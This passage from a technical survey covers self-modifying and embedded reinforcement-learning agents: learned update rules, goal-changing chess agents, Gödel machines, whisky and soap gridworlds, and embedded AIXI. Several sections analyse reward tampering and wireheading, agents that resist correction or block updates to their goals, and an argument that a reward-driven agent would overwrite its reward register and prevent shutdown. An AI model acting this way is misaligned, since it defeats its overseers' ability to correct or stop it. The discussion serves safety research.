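SEAL does not change the rule that converts data into weight changes, but reward can select that rule too. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning rule that a computer had found this way. Under this rule, an agent outputs a policy, estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and other predictions to which the designers assigned no meaning. A second network takes as input a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and all these outputs, and produces targets. The agent's weights then change to bring its policy and predictions closer to the targets.

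During the search, many agents learned under the rule in different environments, and the researchers adjusted the second network to increase the rewards the agents later collected. The resulting rule outperformed existing ones on a standard set of Atari games. Some of its unlabelled predictions rose before large rewards, and others rose before changes in how random the agent's policy was.

So two agents could receive the same reward, with the same error in their reward estimates, and still get different updates because their other predictions differed. The reward prediction error no longer has the special role it has in the formula α × δ × ∇ log π(a|s). But the agent doesn't choose its updates as a learner with a gate does. The second network's weights stay fixed once the search is over, so the update rule is still a fixed outer rule, though a more complicated one.

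To adjust an update rule by gradient, researchers must calculate how the rule affects rewards through the weights it produces. *Meta-Policy Gradients* (2020) explains this calculation for a single update. By the chain rule, the effect of a setting η of the update rule on later reward is the effect of η on the new weights times the effect of those weights on later reward.

We can try this with the step size α in the lever problem from the gate example, where only lever A pays. Pulling either lever raises the weight θ by 0.25 per unit of α. At θ = 0.25, the expected next payment grows by 0.246 per unit of θ. The product of these two rates is 0.0615, so raising α from 1 to 1.1 should add about 0.006 to the expected next payment, and it does.

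### Crediting an action for what the agent learns from it

An agent's actions affect its next weights through the data they produce, but ordinary policy-gradient methods usually ignore this effect. These methods credit an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode and update the weights between episodes, so an action gets no credit for making the agent better in later episodes.

In 2021, Kim and colleagues derived a policy gradient that accounts for later learning when several agents learn at the same time. It includes how an agent's starting weights affect its own later policies and those of the other agents. We can derive a simple version for one agent and one update.

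Suppose the agent starts with weights θ and takes action a. A fixed rule then produces new weights θ′, which depend on the action and on θ. Let V(θ′) be the expected reward in the next episode. Averaged over the agent's possible first actions, the next reward is:

J(θ) = Σ π(a) × V(θ′)

The sum runs over the actions. (If an action can have several outcomes, the sum runs over those too.) Changing θ alters both factors, so the product rule gives two terms. Since the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, as before, these are:

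∇J = average of [V(θ′) × ∇ log π(a)] + average of [(∂θ′/∂θ) × ∇V(θ′)]

The first part, the *data term*, has the same form as REINFORCE, but the reward is what the agent will earn after the update. It strengthens actions whose results made the next weights better. The other part, the *carry-over term*, arises because the new weights equal the old ones plus an update, so better starting weights usually lead to better weights afterwards, whatever the agent does.

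In the lever problem above, the data term for θ is zero because pulling either A or B raises the weight to 0.25. The agent learns equally well from either pull, so neither should receive extra credit for learning. The carry-over term is 0.246.

The data term matters when the agent learns more from some actions than from others. Suppose that in the first episode the agent can rest, for a reward of 0.02, or practise. If it practises, it pulls a lever for no reward, but the update rule raises θ to 0.25, as it would if the agent had been paid. The agent's expected payment in the next episode is 0.562 if it practised and 0.500 if it rested. A separate weight sets the probability of practising; it starts at 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

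- The ordinary policy gradient for that weight is −0.005, because resting pays more in the first episode.
- The data term is 0.25 × (0.562 − 0.500) = 0.0155.
- Together they give 0.0105, so the agent should practise more.

The small immediate reward would have trained the agent never to practise.

SEAL uses the data term almost exactly as derived here. The action is the self-edit, and the reward is the model's performance after the update. Zweiger and colleagues recognise that this reward also depends on the model's weights before the edit, but they can't differentiate it. They therefore treat it as constant with respect to those weights, which drops the carry-over term. As a result, SEAL learns to write good self-edits for its current weights, but isn't directly trained to reach weights from which self-edits work better. The approximation also makes old data unreliable, because a self-edit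 that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one. Zweiger and colleagues therefore generate and test new self-edits with the current model in every round.

They draw a further conclusion that bears on the prediction error. In SEAL, the state of the reinforcement-learning problem includes the model's weights, although the model can't observe them directly. If we include the weights in the state of the practising agent, its value estimate becomes V(s, θ), and the error is:

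δ = r + γV(s′, θ′) − V(s, θ)

With γ = 1, the agent expects a total of 0.541 before it chooses, the average of 0.562 for practising and 0.520 for resting. Practising then gives a prediction error of 0.562 − 0.541 = +0.021, and resting gives −0.021. The ordinary rule would now reinforce practising, even though practising earned no immediate reward. The prediction error can therefore reflect the value of learning, as long as the value estimate takes the weights into account. This is hard for a large network, because the estimate would have to cover billions of possible weight settings or rely on a good summary of them.

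### Hidden gifts

An action can also improve someone else's learning. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2026) study a case in which the recipient never finds out about the help. They named their task after Manitokan, effigies where Indigenous people of the North American plains left goods for others to use.

Two agents move around a grid, and each has a locked door. An agent earns a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1.0 once both doors are open. There is only one key, so the agent that finds it must open its own door and then drop the key for the other to use. Each agent observes only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, so an agent that comes across the key can't tell whether the other has already used it. An episode lasts at most 150 steps.

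Dropping the key leads to reward only if the other agent has learned to pick it up and open a door. Early in training it usually hasn't, and it can't practise while the first agent keeps the key. An early drop therefore brings little reward in its own episode, but it gives the other agent experience that may make later drops worthwhile.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, several designed to assign credit in teams. They ran each with ten random seeds, and each run used 32 copies of the environment with 10,000 episodes per copy. Agents trained with any of the nine opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Some learned to open their own doors but not to share the key, while others almost stopped dropping the key and often failed to open even one door. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

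Telling each agent its own last action did help. Because the agents had a memory, they could now remember dropping the key when the shared reward arrived. With this information, a simple actor–critic learner succeeded far more often than random agents, though its success rate varied a lot over training. The three team algorithms given the same information still failed. An agent can't learn to repeat a helpful action if it has no record of taking it, so an agent that couldn't tell which weight updates it had made couldn't learn to repeat the helpful ones.

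Malenfant and Richards then added a correction to the policy gradient, meant to account for how the other agent's policy changes between updates. Calculating it requires the other agent's policy, so they also tried a "self correction" that uses the agent's own policy instead. In runs of 26,000 episodes, learners with and without the corrections reached fairly high success rates. Self correction gave the steadiest results. Rewarding the agents for behaving more randomly, another common way to stabilise learning, made little difference after the early episodes.

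They also compared self correction with LOLA, an established method in which each agent anticipates how its actions will affect the other's next update. Two versions of LOLA reached similar median success rates but were less stable. Self correction doesn't need access to the other agent's policy but, unlike LOLA, it requires knowing in advance which part of the reward is shared.

It's less clear that self correction works because the agent takes its own learning into account. One step of the derivation replaces the reward times the gradient of the log probability with the log probability times the gradient of the reward, which is not equal in general. If the reward depends on the action but not on the weights, the second expression is zero, while the first gives the ordinary policy gradient. The step therefore needs assumptions that the usual policy-gradient theorem doesn't. Self correction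 also substitutes the agent's own policy for its partner's. The experiment is good evidence that the extra term steadies learning in this task. To test whether it does so by crediting actions for better later weights, one could compare the extra term with the data term in a task where the agent learns alone.

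## Agents that foresee the effect of an update on themselves

The gate learner needed about 2,000 trials to learn whether an update was worth applying, because it could judge the update only by the rewards that came afterwards. If it had known how the levers give rewards and what the weight does, it could have worked out that applying the update was better without testing either option. A *planner* is an agent that chooses actions by predicting their results. A planner with update actions chooses among them by predicting how it would act after each one.

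A planner uses the reward it has just received only as evidence. Suppose it knows that one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but doesn't know which lever gives 1. It predicts 0.5, pulls A and receives 1. It now knows that A always gives 1, so it sets θ as high as it can instead of raising it by 0.25. Suppose instead it knows that a coin toss decides the first reward, whichever lever it pulls. A reward of 1 produces the same prediction error of 0.5, but the planner has no reason to change θ.

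A planner also needs a standard for scoring the futures it predicts. If an update can change that standard, the planner must score those futures by either the old standard or the new one, and its choice of update can depend on which it uses.

### Three ways to value a changed future

Everitt and colleagues study this problem with a second version of their model, in which the agent chooses its next goal, rather than its next policy, along with each world action. The goal is a *utility function*, a rule that assigns every history a score between 0 and 1. From the next step on, the agent acts to maximise the new function. With a discount rate of γ, the total discounted utility can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

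They compare three value functions, which are ways of scoring an action a. In simplified notation, h′ is the history after the action, u the present goal, u_new the goal in force after the action, π the present policy and π_new the policy in force after the action:

- Hedonistic: Q(a) = E[u_new(h′) + γV(h′), acting by π]
- Ignorant: Q(a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′), acting by π]
- Realistic: Q(a) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′), acting by π_new]

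E is the average over what the agent believes may happen, and V scores the later steps in the same way. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal and assumes that it will keep its present policy, whatever changes it makes to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present goal, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it will have then.

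Everitt and colleagues describe an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each move it receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and its goal is to maximise this reward. But the interface has a bug, and the agent discovers that it can type a command that replaces its goal with a function that always returns 1.

We can calculate all three value functions for this example using invented numbers. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent that tries to win averages a reward of 0.6 per step. An agent with the replaced goal has no reason to prefer one move to another, and averages 0.1. The model lets the agent make an ordinary move and change its goal in the same step.

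| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6.0 | 10.0 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 6.0 | 6.0 | Either |
| Realistic | 6.0 | 1.5 | Keep |

If the agent keeps its goal, it expects 0.6 per step, for a total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it changes its goal, its prediction depends on the type of agent. The hedonistic agent expects every step to score 1 under the new goal, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as well as before, so it still predicts 6. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from its present move and 0.1 from each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. All three would play equally badly after the change, so the designer would get 1.5 whatever the agent had predicted.

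### Why the hedonistic agent changes its goal and the realistic one doesn't

Let u′ be the function that returns 1 for every history. Theorem 14 in the paper shows that a policy that selects u′ at every step has at least as high a hedonistic value as any other policy, whatever actions it takes in the world. No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy is worth exactly that. The theorem assumes that u′ is among the goals the agent can select. It also allows ties, so an agent that could already earn a reward of 1 at every step would gain nothing by changing its goal. An agent rewarded for winning at chess would gain, because it cannot win on every move.

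Correctly predicting its future policy wouldn't help the hedonistic agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that an equivalent theorem holds in that case, because the agent's new goal would still give everything a score of 1. They suggest that in the worst case the changed agent would care only about surviving, and might be hard to stop. If the agent calculated its errors from the new goal, it would also stop learning from them. Once it predicted a total of 10, the error at each step would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, whether it won or lost.

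The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may harm itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build either an ignorant or a hedonistic agent.

Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent and makes two main assumptions. The agent's initial policy π₁ must maximise the realistic value exactly. Its beliefs and its goal must also be *modification-independent*, which means that they depend on its world actions and observations but not on the changes it has made to itself. Then, for every history h that the agent's own choices lead to, its current policy πₜ picks an action worth as much as the one its initial policy would have picked:

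Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here Q₁ is the realistic value measured by the original goal. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. Every observation has a probability above zero under the model, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than the original one. Selecting it would be suboptimal, so the agent doesn't. The policy it selects is therefore optimal, and the same argument applies at the next step.

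A realistic agent can still make harmless changes, such as a rewrite that reaches the same decisions faster. Designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification. Hibbard had already proved that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. This result is weaker because other optimal policies might make harmful changes. It holds even for ignorant agents.

However, Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do. It also doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chess program to report wins that never happened, because that would leave the agent's goal unchanged and corrupt only the reward that the goal refers to.

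Realistic agents also cause problems, because foreseeing what an update would do may lead them to block it. If the designers got the original goal wrong, the agent will resist correction. If they wanted it to learn its goal from experience, it may turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn, because learning would lead it to pursue something other than its present goal. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually means taking actions that look worse.

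Existing systems rarely have a goal as explicit as a utility function. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents worked under written statements of values, which some of them could revise as they went. A preliminary reading found that the revised statements became longer and more specific to the task. The range of average final scores across the six groups of agents was also a third as wide as with fixed values. These agents didn't preserve their goals, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because a written instruction is not a function that the agent maximises exactly.

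### When the agent must learn what a change does

In the 2017 whisky test, the agent doesn't know beforehand that drinking will make most of its moves random. Drinking earns 5 points and each step loses 1, so drinking raises the agent's total only if the whisky delays the gold by fewer than five steps, and the delay is usually far longer.

Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, for a million steps. One version kept the usual Q-learning rule and the other used a Sarsa rule. They held the exploration rate at 0.2 until the agent drank the whisky, and told the agent whether it had drunk. They used 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. The Sarsa version learned to avoid the whisky, while the Q-learning version drank it and earned less.

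Q-learning makes the same mistake here as the ignorant chess agent, because it values the future as if the whisky had no effect on its later moves. Sarsa reaches the same answer as a realistic agent, but it has no foresight and learns that whisky is bad only by drinking it and wandering around. This works on a grid that resets after every episode, but it would be a poor way to learn about a change that the agent couldn't undo.

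The failure also depended on how many steps of actual reward Rainbow added up before using its own estimate of the rest. Rainbow usually adds up several. With three steps, the Q-learning version also quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the sum included rewards from some of its drunken wandering. Leike and colleagues therefore used a single step to keep the difference between the two rules clear.

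### Changing only on proof

An agent could also refuse any change that it isn't certain will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with two parts. One interacts with the environment and could be an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility to maximise, including the cost of computing time. For each possible rewrite, it looks for a proof that:

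utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present code

When the program finds a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself. "Continuing with the present code" includes searching further and making any better rewrite it finds later. The proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for an alternative, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof also covers the rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second test to evaluate the first.

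In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine does best by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial code begins with a long set-up phase that earns no reward. A short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. It can make this change before it has ever pressed the lever, so no reward has reinforced the pressing.

A Gödel machine judges changes to itself by its present utility function and takes their consequences into account, so it resembles a realistic agent that requires proof instead of relying on estimates. This makes it very cautious. Any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to skip helpful changes. With limited time, it must also skip changes whose proofs would take too long to find. If its axioms about the environment are wrong, it can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

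### Small mistakes that grow

A real planner may choose an action that is slightly worse than the best one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what is left of Theorem 16 for an *ε-optimiser*, an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available. They require this only of the agent's initial choice, and they keep the assumption of modification-independence. At step t, the agent's current policy is worth less than its original policy, on average, by at most:

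min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The average is over the histories that the agent expects its choices to lead to. The bound grows because of discounting: a loss of size d at step t reduces the value at the start by only γ^(t−1) × d. The agent may accept the loss if this reduction is no more than ε.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent's initial choice is within 0.1% of the maximum possible total of 10. But the bound on the loss rises to about 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44 and 10 after 66, by which point the agent could have turned itself into one that achieves nothing. With γ = 0.99, the same ε allows a total loss only after about 917 steps. These are worst cases, but Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of the bound. By comparison, an agent whose choices stay within ε of the best at *every* step never loses more than ε.

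The bound applies only to the average loss because an agent can afford to ruin its future in unlikely cases. Suppose one observation has a probability of 0.001, and the agent selects a policy that would earn nothing after it. This throws away a future worth 9 at the start, but on average it costs only 0.009, which is less than ε. (The paper's own version of this example seems to swap the likely and unlikely observations.)

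Whether this decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If later rewards are worth less to everyone concerned, the total loss measured from the agent's starting point is still at most ε. But designers may use discounting only to make planning manageable, in which case they would care about step 67 far more than their agent does.

Mistaken beliefs and goals are less dangerous in this model. If an agent maximises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε per step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 with the numbers above. This bound doesn't grow over time, because the agent never accepts a change that looks worse by its own slightly wrong standard. Similar bounds hold for slightly wrong beliefs about the environment and for discounting too steeply. If the agent also makes errors in choosing, the bound grows over time again.

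Tětek and colleagues stress that their agent is still dualistic, because it changes itself through special actions that have no direct effect on the world. They note that it may not be possible to define which events count as self-modification for an embedded agent.

### Keeping the ability to learn

A change can also make an agent worse at learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that accept a change once they can prove that it immediately increases utility on the evidence they have. Unlike a Gödel machine, such an agent doesn't have to consider how the change will affect later ones.

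One of their examples is a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten points, so a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence about the eleventh. Each increase in degree can therefore seem like an improvement while making the learner's success on past examples weaker evidence that it will classify new ones correctly.

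The main theorem concerns the *reachable family*, the set of all predictors that the agent could arrive at under its own rule for accepting changes. This family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way, is finite. "Learnable" here means that, for any margin of error and level of confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough to find, with that confidence, a predictor within that margin of the family's best, whatever distribution the examples come from.

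The capacity limit has to apply to the whole family of versions of the agent, not just to each version separately. A version with a single predictor has zero capacity, but an agent that can move through infinitely many such versions may have unlimited capacity overall.

This result is fairly reassuring for weight updates, because changing the update rule or the learning rate doesn't enlarge the set of predictors that a network can represent. As long as that set has a finite capacity and the agent still finds the predictor that best fits its data, such changes don't destroy learnability. Changes that let the agent represent more predictors, such as adding layers or memory without limit, can destroy it.

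Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin and the new version stays within a family of limited capacity that the designers chose in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.30, the best possible is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can make at most ten changes.

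This works only if the agent can't weaken the tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a test the agent can alter needs a guard, which needs another guard, and they don't claim to have solved this regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes from the theorem that if an agent's capacity grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer change how it behaves in new cases.

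The theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed source. The lever learner violates this assumption because its weights affect which lever it pulls, and so which payments it sees. An agent that learns from its own actions may therefore have problems even if its capacity is limited.

### An agent that could press its own reward button

Turner argued, by reasoning much like the realistic chess agent's, that a trained AI might decline to reward itself. Suppose the AI that puts rubbish in a bin learns what its trainer's reward button does and has the chance to press it. A fixed outer rule would carry out the resulting update, so the AI would directly control only whether the update happens.

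One press of the button could change the AI a great deal. Suppose a single weight sets its probability of pressing, which starts at 0.05. The AI predicts a reward of 0.5, but pressing gives 10. With α = 1, the error of 9.5 raises the weight by 9.5 × 0.95, or about 9, and the probability of pressing rises to 0.998. An AI that wants the rubbish in the bin and foresees this change has a good reason not to press, because afterwards it would stay at the button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

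The argument assumes that training has already given the AI a goal other than reward, and that the AI can predict the button's effect before first pressing it. Turner accepts that an AI which pressed the button by chance early in training would become more likely to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the consequences. Theorem 16 can't justify either assumption, because it starts with an agent that has an explicit goal and knows what its changes do. A colleague of Turner's added that the AI might want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. Everitt and colleagues expect the same resistance to correction from realistic agents.

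*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about an agent that is already motivated by reward. If this agent understands how its training works, it may notice that each past success put a high number in a particular memory location. Given the chance, it would write the number there itself, then try to prevent people from shutting it down or undoing the change. Both arguments could be right about the agents they describe. The disagreement is over which kind of agent training produces, and that is largely an empirical question.

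Another critic agreed with Turner that trained agents won't pursue reward as such, but denied that this makes tampering unlikely. In a dualistic model, reward has its own channel. A real computer has a sensor, a program that turns the sensor's readings into a number, a register that stores the number, and transistors that make up the register. It isn't clear which of these an agent would have to care about to care about "reward". An agent might want a large number in the register, but that is a goal about part of the world, like wanting rubbish in a bin. It might still want the number there even if someone disconnected the register from training.

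The critic then argued that the policies with the highest scores bypass the sensor or overwrite the register, so a powerful enough training procedure would tend to find them. The point about channels is sound, and it means that Turner's test for whether an agent pursues reward has to specify which physical quantity counts as the reward. The prediction about training is less certain, because a policy-gradient rule can reinforce tampering only after the agent has tampered, or done something that shares weights with tampering, and the agent may never do either.

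Others in the discussion pointed out an exception for agents that plan with a model of the world and apply their reward function to the outcomes they predict. Such an agent has no reason to corrupt the function, because it would judge the corrupted future by the function it has now. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt and three co-authors later used causal diagrams to determine when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward process. Planning by the current reward function is one of the conditions that remove this incentive.

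Turner restricts his thesis to model-free methods, which don't plan. A different objection is that a simple learning rule can produce a network that behaves like a planner. Suppose a network with no memory learns to pull the better of two levers, and the levers swap payoffs after training ends. The network will keep pulling the wrong one. But suppose the same rule trains a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, on levers that swap payoffs from time to time. Even after its weights are frozen, this network will respond to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching to the other.

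A person who calculated the odds would do much the same. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%, with a 1% chance that the levers swap before each pull. Someone who starts out certain which lever is good should change levers after five failures in a row.

The example shows that we can't infer how a trained network works from the simplicity of the rule that trained it. It doesn't show that getting payments is the network's goal, because the network may only be using them as evidence about the levers. To find out, we would have to give it a way to fake a payment. If the network contains a planner, that planner could value changes to itself in a hedonistic, ignorant or realistic way, and knowing that REINFORCE trained it wouldn't tell us which.

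## Formal models that place the agent inside its environment

The planners in the previous section could change their policies or goals only through special actions that the model supplied. Other models put more of the agent inside the environment, where other events can also change its weights. These models differ in where they place the agent's internals, what can change them, whether reward is still a separate signal, and whether we can still say that a result reinforced an action.

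### An agent in the environment's memory

Shane Legg's universal intelligence measure scores an agent by how well it does across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality defines the ideal agent as the best program that a given machine can run. In both, the agent deals with a world outside itself. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) combines the two ideas into a measure for an agent whose environment computes it, can modify it, and limits it in time and space.

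A *space-embedded* agent shares its storage with the environment. A *space-time embedded* agent also has no processor of its own, so the environment performs all its computations.

For the lever learner, the first step makes θ a number in shared memory. The learner's program may raise θ to 0.25 after a good payment, and the environment may then overwrite that value. After the second step, the environment runs the learner's program, so it also carries out the rise to 0.25. We can still ask whether a change to θ came through the program or bypassed it, but first we have to find the program in the environment's memory.

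In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the agent in the more extreme model as just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. They agree that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

That doubt is reasonable for reinforcement, because a tape full of bits has no labels for the policy, the actions or the reward. To claim that a payment reinforced a pull, we would have to decide which pattern is the learner, which is a pull and which is a payment. We could then change the payment and see whether later pulls became more frequent. The reward would also be stored on the tape, so the agent or anything else in the environment could overwrite it.

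### A brain that the environment can replace

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis, keeps the labels. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function and a discount rate. It includes neither the policy nor the learning algorithm. Miles adds agents to the model, each with a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain", which is a function:

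brain(reward, percepts, available actions) → (action, next brain)

The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Each agent's sensors report on the state, the rewards and the other agents.
2. Each brain outputs an action and the brain that will replace it.
3. The reward function calculates every agent's reward.
4. The transition function takes the state, the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents.

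The brain can therefore change a weight in step 2, and the environment can change it again in step 4 of the same round. The brain's output resembles the action–policy pairs in Everitt and colleagues' model, but in that model the environment could not override the choice.

Including the brains also makes the whole system Markovian, meaning that its present state is enough to predict what comes next. An ordinary decision process with a learner attached is Markovian only if we add the learner's weights to the state. However, Miles points out that the model is general enough to permit impossible set-ups, such as two agents whose sensors each return the other's output.

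Miles tested the model on a harder version of the whisky problem. The agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then returns to its starting point. The whisky permanently raises the agent's exploration rate. In the 2017 version the effect ended with the episode, so an agent could learn from a bad experience and start the next episode with its normal exploration rate. Q-learning does badly in Miles's version because it finds the whisky while exploring and then moves mostly at random.

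Adding a coffee square that resets the exploration rate to 0.05 solved the problem. The Q-learning agent learned to drink the coffee and avoid going back to the whisky. It could learn this because the whisky had changed only how often it explored, leaving its table of value estimates intact.

Miles then added soap, which erases the table, and Q-learning again failed to reach a high reward. On this grid, the prediction errors are correct and the update rule works as designed. Each visit to the goal raises the estimates for the moves that led there, but the soap then erases those estimates. The agent can't use prediction errors to learn that soap is harmful, because it would have to store that lesson in the table that soap erases.

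Miles's own algorithm, *just-copy-it*, avoids this problem by testing modifications on a copy of the agent. When the agent finds a square that would modify it, it sends the copy there, waits 1,000 steps, and accepts the modification only if the copy's average reward was higher than the agent's own had been. This agent learned to avoid the soap. The algorithm requires a sensor that identifies modifying squares, the ability to make copies, and soap that affects only the agent that steps on it.

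The copy does not remove the noise that made single updates hard for the gate learner to judge. In one run, the copy that drank the whisky happened to earn more, so the original drank it too. The agent also consistently refused a camera that would have let it see further, because the extra detail made its table too large to learn from in 1,000 steps.

Miles keeps two parts of the dualistic model. Each agent receives its reward through a channel that nothing in the environment can alter, although its brain may ignore the reward. Each brain is also a single unit, so Miles's model has no natural way to describe a brain cut in half. The whisky can change the exploration rate only because Miles limited that example to brains that have one.

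We can still define reinforcement in this model, but the definition needs more care than it did under a fixed outer rule. Suppose the lever learner pulls A, receives a reward of 1 and raises θ from 0 to 0.25. A virus then subtracts 1 from θ, so π(A) ends at 0.321, below the original 0.500. If the reward had been 0, θ would have fallen to −0.25 and then, after the virus, to −1.25, leaving π(A) at 0.223. The reward of 1 therefore made A more likely than a reward of 0 would have, even though the learner is now less likely to pull A than before.

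Suppose the virus sets θ to −1 whatever its previous value. Then π(A) is 0.269 after either payment, so the payment has no effect on it. As with a policy that ignores its errors, we can test for reinforcement only by changing the payment, not by comparing the learner before and after a payment.

### One distribution over actions and percepts

Nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI also treats its own actions as given and uses its hypotheses only to predict percepts (observations and rewards). Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call *joint AIXI*, which treats actions and percepts as one sequence that a single program might have generated. They consider this the most direct way to embed AIXI in its environment.

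In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting percepts well. In joint AIXI, it must also predict the agent's actions, so the agent's choices become evidence about the world.

A small invented example shows the danger. An agent has two possible actions, and each percept copies the action before it. One hypothesis, Copy, gives each action a probability of 0.5 but correctly predicts that the percept will copy it. The other, Habit, predicts every action correctly but gives each actual percept a probability of only 0.6.

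Each step multiplies Copy's weight by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and Habit's by 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. After 20 steps, the ratio of Habit's weight to Copy's has grown by a factor of 38, so the joint learner gives more weight to the hypothesis that is worse at predicting the environment. If the learner had scored the hypotheses only on percepts, that ratio would have shrunk by a factor of about 27,000.

Joint AIXI considers many more hypotheses than Copy and Habit. If some program can predict its actions, one of these hypotheses combines that program with the copying rule and beats both. So Joint AIXI can fail in this environment only if no program could generate its actions.

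Wyeth and Hutter show that it can fail in that case. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the agent's confidence that the next percept will copy its action does not converge to 1. The probability the agent assigns to the actual percept sequence falls to zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's stays above a positive constant.

Uncomputable actions matter because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is uncomputable, so its own behaviour is not among the possibilities it considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, as if an adversary had chosen the actions. They point out that joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions itself, so they haven't shown that it would fail in practice.

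Part of the trouble is that the universal distribution includes programs that stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. If we divide each probability by their total, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether this extends to environments with randomness.

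Joint AIXI is part of its environment only according to its own beliefs. It has no weights in the environment, and its policy is still a fixed function from histories to actions, so a virus has nothing to change. A reward arrives as part of a percept and changes its beliefs, which then affect its next action. As with other policies on histories, reinforcement can only be a pattern in the actions that the policy assigns to different histories.

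Wyeth and Hutter prefer another variant, *reflective AIXI*. Its hypotheses can consult an oracle that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, so they can cover the agent's own behaviour. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they say it isn't clear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement.

### An agent that predicts its own learning

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts by criticizing reinforcement. It traces model-free reinforcement learning back to Thorndike's law of effect, by which an agent repeats what worked. This serves the agent well if the future resembles the past, but it goes wrong among other learners, because they may have changed by the time the agent repeats an action.

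Their alternative is an agent with beliefs about *universes*. A universe λ describes the agent and its environment together, including how the agent learns. It has two parts:

- λ(a | h), the probability that the agent takes action a after history h
- λ(e | h, a), the probability that percept e follows

The agent combines many such universes into a weighted mixture ρ and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every action and percept. The first part of the mixture, ρ(a | h), is the agent's *self-model*.

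The agent always predicts its own actions with a self-model, but whether it uses those predictions depends on how it plans. In one version, it works out the best course of action over an infinite future and ignores the self-model. In a more practical version, it looks only one step ahead and chooses the action that maximizes the immediate reward plus the value of continuing as the self-model predicts.

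The one-step planner also predicts its own learning. Its history contains many cases where it improved on what its self-model predicted, so the self-model learns this pattern and begins to predict further improvements. Meulemans and colleagues call such an agent *self-learning aware*.

The agent that could rest or practise would benefit from this. If its self-model predicts that practising will increase its later rewards by more than the reward for resting, it practises, even if no prediction error has yet reinforced that choice.

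However, the agent predicts its learning only through the effects on its behaviour. A hypothesis may include a program that changes some weights, but the hypothesis predicts only actions and percepts. If a weight change never affected an action, the agent could not detect it. The agent also does not choose how to update its beliefs, because it always follows Bayes' rule, which its actions cannot change. Its actions can influence its learning only by affecting what evidence it receives.

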